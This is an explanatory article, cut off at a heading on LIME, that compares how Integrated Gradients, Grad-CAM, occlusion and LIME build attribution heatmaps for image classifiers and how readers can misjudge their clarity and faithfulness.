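# Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and LIME: How Clear and Useful Their Image Explanations Are to People

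## What a heatmap over an image is meant to tell its reader

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the output of an image classifier, a program that labels images. Researchers also call it a saliency map, or a heatmap when the scores are shown as colours over the image. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible parts of the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that they could also show doctors which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

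Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME are four of the standard methods for making such a map. For the same photograph and classifier, Integrated Gradients produces fine speckle, Grad-CAM a soft blur, occlusion coarse blocks, and LIME a handful of cut-out pieces. Supporters of attribution maps have claimed that both novices and experts can read them easily. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found very little research that had tested this claim on actual users.

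### From a photograph to a class score

An image classifier receives a photograph, say of a husky standing on snow, as a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel. It returns one number, called a class score, for each label on its list. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, usually have 1,000 labels. Most human studies of attribution maps used convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in layer after layer and then turn the results into class scores.

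The score can be raw, meaning it can be any number, or converted to a probability. The conversion, called softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three labels, that the photograph scores 5 for "Siberian husky", 4 for "Alaskan malamute" and 2 for "wolf". Softmax then gives the husky about 71%. If the malamute's score fell to 2 and nothing else changed, the husky's probability would rise to 91%, although its raw score stayed at 5. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Grad-CAM also uses raw scores, while occlusion and LIME in their original forms use the probability, so two maps captioned "husky" may not explain the same number.

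### Gradients and altered images

Making one pixel of the photograph slightly brighter moves the husky score a little, up or down. The gradient for that pixel is the amount the score moves per unit of change in the pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues made maps directly from these gradients, with the brightness of each pixel in the map showing the size of its gradient. Because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, it does not give the score the photograph would get with the dog gone.

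Two of the four methods use gradients. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017) adds up each pixel's gradients as the image fades in from a baseline, often all black, that represents "no information". Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients at a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, to find the parts of the grid that raise the class score.

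The other two methods, occlusion and LIME, alter the image and measure how the model's score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) introduced occlusion, which moves a grey square across the photograph and records how far the class probability falls at each position. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the photograph into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and estimates from the resulting scores how much each patch contributed.

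Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, whereas Occlusion and LIME only need to run it repeatedly, so they also work on models whose internals are secret. But both methods rely on images unlike anything in the training data, such as a husky with a grey square covering its head. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about tests that alter pixels, noting that the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on such images.

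### Clear, plausible, faithful, useful

People who call a heatmap "good" can mean at least four things. Clarity is how easily a reader can tell which part of the image the map marks. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person would have pointed to. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on. Usefulness is how much better readers who see the map perform on a task, as measured against a group that doesn't see it.

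Suppose that nearly every husky in the training photographs stood on snow, and that the snow is what pushes up the husky score. A map that draws a clean outline round the dog is then clear and plausible, and it is wrong about the model. A map that lights up the snow looks like a mistake and is the faithful one. It is also the one a developer needs. (Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier of this sort, except that there snow meant "wolf".)

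Experiments with planted shortcuts come close to both halves of the example. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training images. When shown a sheep without the patch, it often answered "cow", and the Grad-CAM map of such an error mostly marked the sheep. A reader would learn nothing about the patch from that map, though no map can highlight something that is not in the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a watermark in the corner of face photographs varied with the label, "smiling" or "not smiling". Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is not one of the four methods, highlighted the watermark, where nobody would point if asked to show a smile.

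Natural images show a smaller version of the same gap. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people attend when they classify an image or explain its label. The human maps showed what the image classifiers relied on less faithfully than the Grad-CAM maps did.

Plausibility is still useful. In medicine, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes measuring it as the overlap between the heatmap and the area an expert has marked. A heatmap for pneumonia, for example, should highlight the places where a radiologist expects to see signs of the disease. But overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness, because the background can legitimately affect a model's prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues show a heatmap for a cabbage butterfly that also highlights the leaf the butterfly is sitting on. A test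 that counts only pixels on the butterfly as correct would give this map a lower score.

A reader also cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that someone who already knew this would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to images. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation simplifies, and they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

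Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, because the nicer-looking maps go with correct answers, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

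Clarity is the easiest of the four to confuse with the others, partly because studies ask about several at once. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 survey participants to choose the heatmap with the "clearest and most accurate explanation" and told them to avoid maps so broad that they became uninformative. Such maps are diffuse, meaning they spread importance over so much of the image that they single out no part. But participants could have chosen a map for its sharp edges, for its match with their own idea of the object, or for both.

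### What a faithful map still leaves open

Even if the husky's heatmap is faithful and marks the dog's head, the reader still has to decide where the marked area ends. Importance usually fades gradually, so someone has to choose a cut-off. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's highest value. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the top 5% of pixels, about 2,500 in an image 224 pixels square. They used these as a sample of the object's colours to fill in the rest of it, because a map may catch only an object's most distinctive part. A bright spot on the muzzle could therefore mean that the network used the muzzle alone, or that the muzzle is the peak of a region covering the whole head. LIME's crisp edges don't settle this, because they come from the algorithm that divided up the photograph, not from the classifier.

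A heatmap that highlights the head also doesn't show which of its features mattered, such as the shape of the ears, the grey and white colouring or the texture of the fur. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species, whose heatmaps look almost identical because they tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the bird. Some properties have no location at all. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain why.

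This gap may affect which features readers think of. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people with technical backgrounds which features a convolutional network was sensitive to when detecting cats and horses. Things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the features named by people who saw LRP heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people who saw none. The rest were general properties such as colour and image quality. These figures are shares of each person's answers, so they do not show that the maps made anyone forget about colour, though the researchers suspected this might happen.

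The last ambiguity concerns the alternative. "Why husky?" can mean "why husky and not malamute?" or "why a dog at all?", and the right map may differ. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort these questions along two axes. One is the reference frame: a question is pointwise if it concerns a single answer and contrastive if it sets that answer against another. The other is granularity, which runs from a single class, such as one breed, to a group, such as all dogs. Each question corresponds to a different quantity for the map to explain, and the scheme looks like this for the husky:

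| Question | Quantity the map explains |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | The husky score |
| Why dog? | The scores of all dog breeds, added together |
| Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | The husky score minus the Shih-tzu score |
| Why husky and not another dog? | The husky score minus the sum for the other breeds |
| Why dog and not cat? | The sum for dogs minus the sum for cats |

In an example from Elisha and colleagues, fur texture may matter a great deal for telling a husky from a Shih-tzu but not at all for telling a dog from a cat. Ordinary Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps belong in the top row, and a reader with one of the other questions in mind will misread them. The taxonomy is based on an argument about what users want to know. Its creators tested it by calculation on ten methods and four models, but did not test it on readers.

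How much it matters that a heatmap leaves out the alternative label depends on which labels are being compared. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) printed maps of one dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that looked essentially the same, and concluded that a map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. That conclusion is too strong when the labels belong to different objects. Selvaraju and colleagues got separate Grad-CAM maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture, and when a network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, LIME highlighted the fretboard as the reason.

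Look-alike classes are harder to explain. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how one network separated huskies from malamutes, using image crops that represented the six most important concepts for each breed. The two sets of crops looked too similar to show how the network chose between the breeds. Pasting a person into the corner of sixty images showed that the network relied partly on something other than the dog. The average husky probability fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute probability, while a black patch in the same place lowered it only to 0.342.

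### What different tests can show

With so many meanings of "good" in play, different tests can favour different maps. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and a third method using ratings, task performance and mathematical measures, and the three kinds of evidence disagreed about which was best. Research on attribution maps falls into six kinds:

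- Measurements made without readers can estimate faithfulness, and can check whether a map is compact or falls on the object.
- Ratings record which maps people prefer, trust or believe they understand.
- Recognition tests show whether the highlighted parts are enough for a person to name the object.
- Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, shows whether they have understood how it behaves.
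- Tests with right and wrong answers mixed together show whether a map helps people catch the model's errors.
- Display experiments change the colours, cut-offs or region shapes, and so reveal how much of a reader's impression comes from the drawing.

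## How Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM produce their maps

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM both use gradients, but Integrated Gradients takes them at the input pixels and Grad-CAM takes them at a late layer of the network. Much of what looks odd in either kind of map comes from how the method calculates the map, and a reader who doesn't know this may mistake it for a fact about the network.

### Where a plain gradient fails

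Once the husky score has levelled off near its maximum, making the fur slightly brighter barely changes it. The gradient can then be close to zero even on the pixels that raised the score, which researchers call saturation.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate how plain gradients can miss an important input with a single-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a function used throughout convolutional networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A plain gradient map would therefore give x a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

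The outputs of real classifiers level off in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) fades photographs in from a baseline image and plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The score for the correct class rises while the photograph is still faint, then barely changes as the photograph becomes clearer.

### Adding up gradients as the image fades in

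Integrated Gradients gets round saturation by measuring gradients all the way from the baseline to the photograph, including the stretch where the score is still rising. For each pixel value i, the attribution is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline and F is the class score. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full photograph, and the integral is the average gradient along the straight path between them. The formula multiplies this average by the input minus the baseline. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which equals the full rise in F.

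A computer can't take the gradient at infinitely many points, so in practice it approximates the average:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Make a series of images at equal steps between the baseline and the photograph.
3. Run each image through the network and use backpropagation to find the gradient of the class score for every pixel value.
4. Average the gradients for each pixel value and multiply by the input minus the baseline.
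5. Add the results for red, green and blue, which leaves one number per pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. They check this using completeness, the property that the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline. If the total is off, they advise using more steps. Since a black baseline scores close to zero for most labels, the map in effect divides the husky score among the pixels.

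Integrated Gradients can be calculated by hand for the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 2), with the baseline at (0, 0). A fraction α of the way along the straight path from the baseline, the inputs are α and 2α. The gradient for x₁ equals the other input, 2α, which averages 1 over the path. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives an attribution of 1. The gradient for x₂ is α, which averages one half, and multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 2, also gives 1. The two attributions sum to 2, which is f(1, 2) minus f(0, 0). Plain gradients at the end point would be 2 and 1, making x₁ seem twice as important as x₂. With the 20-step approximation, each attribution is 1.05 and the total is 2.10, which is 5% too high. With 300 steps, the total is 2.007.

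Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the second is never the smaller one along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, giving each input one half. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

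Integrated Gradients uses a straight path because it is the simplest, and because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness from different sets of conditions. These proofs concern the rules for sharing credit and don't show that the resulting picture is easy to read or that black is the right starting image.

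### Why a black baseline cannot mark a black object

The first factor in the formula is the input minus the baseline. If a pixel has the same colour as the baseline, this factor is zero, and so is the attribution, however large the gradients are. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always get zero attribution, and dark pixels get less than bright ones with the same average gradient. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, for example, a pixel at 0.05 gets one nineteenth of the attribution of a pixel at 0.95.

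In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) apply Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a photograph of a black beetle. The map leaves the centre of the beetle empty and marks the bright background, so a reader could easily conclude that the network had recognised the beetle from its surroundings. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same gap on the black parts of a killer whale, and shows that baselines of other colours leave gaps where the image has those colours.

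The zero is correct in one sense, because the baseline represents missing information, which should receive no importance. But black pixels can be empty background in one photograph and part of a beetle in another. The 2020 article compares this to a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet with a baseline of all zeros it would receive no importance.

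Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and scores near zero. Random noise also qualifies, but they found that black can give cleaner pictures of edges. A low score alone does not make an image a good baseline. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that it scored zero for "elephant", but a map made with that photograph as the baseline would show traces of the alteration.

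Several other baselines reduce the problem of black pixels getting no attribution, but each has a drawback. The pair of black and white baselines in the table comes from *XRAI*, and most of the others come from the 2020 article.

| Baseline | What it improves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| White | Black objects can light up | White objects cannot |
| Black and white together | The two distances for any pixel add up to 1, so no colour is at a disadvantage | The calculation takes twice as long |
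| The most distant valid colour for each pixel | No pixel matches its baseline | The baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent absence |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Detail is missing in a way that people find natural | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little credit |
| One image of random noise | No single colour is always invisible | Some pixels match the noise by chance, and the map changes from run to run |
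| The average over many noise images | Chance matches matter less | Someone still has to choose the kind of noise |

Integrated Gradients compares a photograph with a baseline, so two maps of the same photograph from the same network can look different just because they use different baselines. If a caption omits the baseline, readers can't tell from it what the photograph was compared with.

### Why the maps look speckled

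Integrated Gradients scores every pixel separately, and its formula doesn't require neighbouring pixels to have similar scores. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph gets 50,176 scores, and the reader has to find the shape in them.

A simulation in *XRAI* shows how unreliable a single pixel's score can be. Kapishnikov and colleagues built functions of two pixels that peak when both have the value 127 and take random lower values elsewhere. The two pixels matter equally at the peak, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them no credit because its attributions also depend on how the function behaves far from the peak. The sum of the two attributions was always right. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" had positive and negative pixels on both animals, but their total was positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside one around the dog. A single pixel's score is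 therefore weaker evidence than the total over a region, though that total is hard to judge by eye.

Gradients also fluctuate sharply. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked one pixel's gradients as the noise increased. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the gradients for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal. This is expected in a network built from ReLUs, because a ReLU's slope jumps between zero and one. Two adjacent pixels of the same grey fur can get quite different scores.

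Averaging along the path only partly evens out these fluctuations. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examined the path from a black baseline to a photograph. In one example, the class score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients remained large, many of them at pixels unrelated to the label. Gradients pointing in random directions would cancel out, but these tended to be similar from step to step, so they added up. In a map for a photograph of a house finch, this left marks scattered well away from the bird.

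*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) found in a test on 100 images that Integrated Gradients also assigned most of its attribution early in the path, when the image is still faint and doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. The straight path is partly responsible. It brings in every feature at the same rate, so fine texture is present from the first step along with the main shapes (*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, 2026).

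Smilkov and colleagues say that the pixels scattered across the image might be central to the network's decision. A reader can't tell from the map which of them matter and which are noise.

### Smoothing, regions and other paths

SmoothGrad, a method proposed by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, makes a map of each copy and averages the maps. For the convolutional network Inception v3, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking results, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging also works with Integrated Gradients. The evidence for SmoothGrad was the researchers' own inspection of the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged its maps more coherent than those from Integrated Gradients or plain gradients.

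SmoothGrad's random changes push some pixel values outside the valid range, making them darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these values, which it finds in almost every SmoothGrad map, and adapts the sampling to reduce them.

XRAI uses Integrated Gradients, with black and white baselines, but scores regions instead of pixels. It divides the photograph into segments of similar pixels six times, at different scales, and widens each segment by five pixels to include the edges of objects. It then adds up the pixel attributions in each segment, picks the segment with the most attribution per unit of area, and repeats this until it has ranked the whole image. In one photograph of a balloon, specks of strong attribution elsewhere dropped out because the attributions in their regions summed to almost zero.

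The result is a set of solid shapes that often follow the object's outline. As with LIME's superpixels, the segmentation algorithm produces the outline, and the classifier only determines how the regions are ranked.

Other repairs change the path. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values, so the path depends on the network as well as on the photograph and the baseline. This steers the path away from places where the score changes erratically, and the attributions still satisfy completeness. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that this method produced less noise outside the object.

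Work on this continued in 2026. Spectral Integrated Gradients adds the image's dominant structures first and the fine detail later. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* averages over many baselines taken along the path to make the map less dependent on one starting image. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* proposes Reveal-IG, which assigns most of the attribution late in the path, when the image is closer to the real photograph.

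All these repairs make the maps clearer. But if a network did rely on a few isolated pixels, averaging over noisy copies or over regions could remove those pixels from the map along with the noise.

### How Grad-CAM weighs the channels of a late layer

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids called channels or feature maps. Each channel records where in the image one learned pattern occurs and how strongly. In early layers the patterns are simple, and in late layers they can correspond to parts of objects, such as ears. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it has these more meaningful patterns and still keeps some information about location, which the layers after it lose. Maps made from earlier layers were worse at telling classes apart.

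Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all the cells in the channel:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the raw class score, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. A channel gets a positive weight if strengthening it would, on average, raise the class score, and a negative weight if strengthening it would lower the score. The method then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together, and sets everything below zero to zero:

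Map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, a photograph contains a husky and a cat, and the last layer has only two channels of 2 × 2 cells, one that responds to pointed dog ears and one that responds to whiskers. The gradients of the husky score for the four cells of the ear channel are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so the channel's weight, which is their average, is 0.5. For the whisker channel, the gradients are −0.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8, so its weight is −0.5.

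| Cell | Ears | Whiskers | Weighted sum | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

In the finished map, the top left cell is bright and the other three are blank. The bottom left is blank because it contains neither pattern. The top right is blank because the evidence for and against the husky cancels out. The bottom right holds the strongest evidence in the picture, but it is blank because that evidence counts against the husky.

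Averaging the gradients also loses information. The score was twice as sensitive to the ear channel in the top left cell as anywhere else, but Grad-CAM gives the channel the same weight of 0.5 in every cell. A cell can therefore be highlighted because a channel is active there, even if the score depends little on the channel in that cell.

Grad-CAM's last step enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cells' values. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every step along its path.

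### Why the result is a blur

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reduce a photograph 224 pixels square to a 7 × 7 grid in the last convolutional layer. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the Grad-CAM map has only 49 values for 50,176 pixels. VGG-16 and AlexNet, the networks in the original Grad-CAM experiments, have a 14 × 14 grid with cells about 16 pixels wide. In a full-length photograph of a husky, an eye may be much smaller than a cell in either grid.

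The soft edges of a Grad-CAM blob come from enlarging the map. Suppose one cell has the map's maximum value, 2, and the next has 0. Interpolation fills the 32 pixels between their centres with an even slope from 2 down to 0, whatever the photograph shows there. An outline around everything above 15% of the maximum, the cut-off that Selvaraju and colleagues used for drawing boxes, then extends about 11 pixels into the cell whose value is 0. A glow that extends from the dog onto the snow is therefore no reason to think that the network used the snow at the edge.

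The enlarged map may also merge neighbouring objects, showing one patch over two dogs' heads if they fall in adjacent cells. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that in pictures with several objects, such as two snails or two birds, Grad-CAM tended to centre on the area between them, which might leave a reader wondering what the network detected there. They also found that lowering the cut-off usually made a single spot grow. For a Sussex spaniel, Grad-CAM started from one eye and expanded outwards, while XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout separately.

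Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they reasoned that negative areas probably belong to other classes. They also found that maps that kept the negative values located the named object less accurately. Removing these values helps someone who wants to find the dog, but is less helpful for someone who wants to know why the husky score was low. For that purpose, they offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that count against the class. In the example above, the weights would become −0.5 and 0.5, and only the bottom right cell would light up.

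Unlike Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients keeps evidence against a label as negative numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found that the edges of lesions on the retina had positive attributions while their interiors had negative ones. Readers can see this difference only if the map uses separate colours for positive and negative values, and many maps show only the size of each number.

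### Finer versions of Grad-CAM

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation. This earlier gradient method produces sharp pictures but barely distinguishes one class from another. For a "tiger cat", the Grad-CAM map shows where the cat is and guided backpropagation fills in its stripes. The detail is easier to recognise, but it comes from guided backpropagation and has any faults that method has.

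Later methods in this family, called class activation maps, weight the channels differently. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients within each channel to handle several objects of the same class better. Layer-CAM gives each cell its own weight, so it can use earlier layers with finer grids. Score-CAM uses no gradients and weights each channel by the network's score when only the area marked by that channel is visible. According to *MorphoSHAP*, these methods still lack precise object boundaries and often highlight diffuse regions.

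### What changes with vision transformers

Researchers developed both methods when convolutional networks dominated image classification. Vision transformers, now more common, divide a photograph into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between the tokens. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, has patches 16 pixels wide, so a photograph 224 pixels square becomes 196 patch tokens. An extra class token collects information from the others, which the model uses to predict the label.

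Integrated Gradients needs only the gradients at the pixels, so its formula and the completeness check apply unchanged to transformers, though the map can look different. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that some transformers, such as Swin, restrict attention to small windows of the image. This limits how gradients flow between windows and can leave marks in the map along the window borders. These marks come from the network's design and don't match anything in the photograph.

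Grad-CAM needs more adaptation, because a transformer has no convolutional channels. People usually drop the class token, arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, and treat each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a channel. The weighted sum and the cut-off then work as before, with cells 16 pixels wide. Someone still has to choose where in the network to take the tokens from, which affects what the map means.

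*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of a transformer that Grad-CAM can use. A common choice, which a popular software library also uses, is the normalisation step just before attention in one of the blocks. *MorphoSHAP* used this step in the last block of ViT-B/16. Other researchers use the attention values, or the tokens after attention has mixed them. Tokens in deeper layers contain more information from the rest of the image, so a bright cell over the husky's ear may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture. If the model predicts the label from the class token alone, using the patch tokens after the last block produces a blank map, because those tokens no longer affect the score and their gradients are all zero.

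Papers rarely make these choices clear. Among more than 550 papers, Wall and colleagues found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close variant to vision transformers, and most of those 175 did not fully describe how they applied it. Two maps labeled "Grad-CAM" may therefore show different quantities, and a reader can't tell from the picture which quantity each map shows.

Nishankar and colleagues found that how attribution methods ranked on convolutional networks did not reliably predict how they ranked on transformers. The study tested 13 methods, including the four compared here, on eight networks, including at least one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best on a standard test of whether the map points inside a box around the object, both on convolutional networks and on most transformers. They did poorly on transformers that use linear attention,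 which needs less computation than standard attention. A stricter test against the object's exact shape suggested that the high scores came more from the box test's leniency than from accurate maps. The two methods were also less stable under slight changes to the input on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other.

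## How occlusion and LIME produce their maps

Occlusion and LIME only rerun the classifier on altered photographs, so both work unchanged on vision transformers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) applied them to ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Whoever runs either method must still choose which parts to cover, what to cover them with and how many altered photographs to try, and each choice affects the map.

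### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion's square patch moves across the photograph row by row, by a fixed step. With the patch centred on row i and column j, the value in the map is the fall in the class score:

Dᵢⱼ = P(x) − P(xᵢⱼ)

Here P is the class score, x is the photograph and xᵢⱼ is the photograph with the patch in place. Suppose the husky probability is 0.71 and falls to 0.31 when the patch covers an eye. The value there is 0.40. If covering some malamute-like fur raises the probability to 0.80, the value there is −0.09, because the fur counted against "husky".

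Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, used this formula with a black patch. Zeiler and Fergus instead plotted the probability that remained with the patch at each position, so the most important places in their maps have the lowest values. Someone used to ordinary heatmaps could easily mistake these places for the least important.

Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label at each position of the square. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. A heatmap for a single class doesn't show which label takes over. Occlusion also showed that a strong response inside the network doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but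 the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

### Patch size, step and cost

Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, points out that occlusion needs one forward pass for every position of the patch. In a photograph 224 pixels square, a 32-pixel patch that moves in steps of 16 pixels has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions along each side. That makes 13 × 13 = 169 runs of the model, plus one for the uncovered photograph. Smaller steps quickly raise the cost:

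| Step, with a 32-pixel patch | Positions along each side | Runs with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 7 | 49 |
| 16 pixels | 13 | 169 |
| 8 pixels | 25 | 625 |
| 1 pixel | 193 | 37,249 |

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) centred patches of three sizes on each of a photograph's 50,176 pixels, which takes 150,528 runs per network. This took about two hours per image for their 60 networks, so they made the full set of maps for only a few images.

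A smaller step makes the map smoother, but the patch size still limits its detail. Suppose the eye in the example fits inside one 16-pixel block, and each pixel's value is the average score drop from the patches that cover it. With a 32-pixel patch and a step of 16, four patch positions cover the eye, and each lowers the score by 0.40, so the eye's block gets 0.40. The four blocks next to it get 0.20, because half of the patches that cover them also cover the eye, and the four diagonal blocks get 0.10. The map marks a square 48 pixels wide, which is nine times the area of the eye's block.

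Small patches have the opposite problem. A 3-pixel patch hides only nine of the image's 50,176 pixels and leaves most of the eye visible, so the score may barely change. The map would then be faint, but many programs stretch each map to fill the whole colour scale. Re Depaolini and Hasson, for example, rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1. After rescaling, a map whose largest drop is 0.002 looks as vivid as one whose largest drop is 0.40, and readers can't tell the difference unless the caption gives the original figure.

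There is no standard patch size. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the results for patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues used 12-pixel patches with a step of 8 and averaged the results where patches overlapped. They chose these settings by looking at example maps, which is sensible but may favour settings that produce plausible pictures.

The map also depends on which score is used. Dembinsky and colleagues recorded the change in the raw score rather than the probability. Suppose a network with three labels gives "husky" a raw score of 12 and the other two labels 2 each. If a patch lowers the husky score by 4, to 8, the probability only falls from 0.9999 to 0.995, so a map of probabilities would be nearly blank at that position.

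### What the covering colour adds

Covering a patch removes what was there and adds something new. Zeiler and Fergus covered patches with grey, Hsu and Li with black, and Dembinsky and colleagues with zeros, which represent an average colour in their normalised images. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels.

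The patch that covers part of an image can itself act as evidence. A black square on snow has four sharp edges and a dark interior, and a network may respond to them as it would to a real object. Hsu and Li mention the concern that masks introduce such spurious structures. In the husky and malamute experiment described earlier, a black patch in the corner of the photographs slightly lowered the average husky probability. The corners may have contained some evidence for "husky", or the patch itself may have lowered the probability, and an occlusion map shows the same drop in either case.

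The covering colour can also hide too little. A grey square over grey fur barely changes the colour. Similarly, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns no importance to the pixels of a black beetle.

### How LIME gets from superpixels to weights

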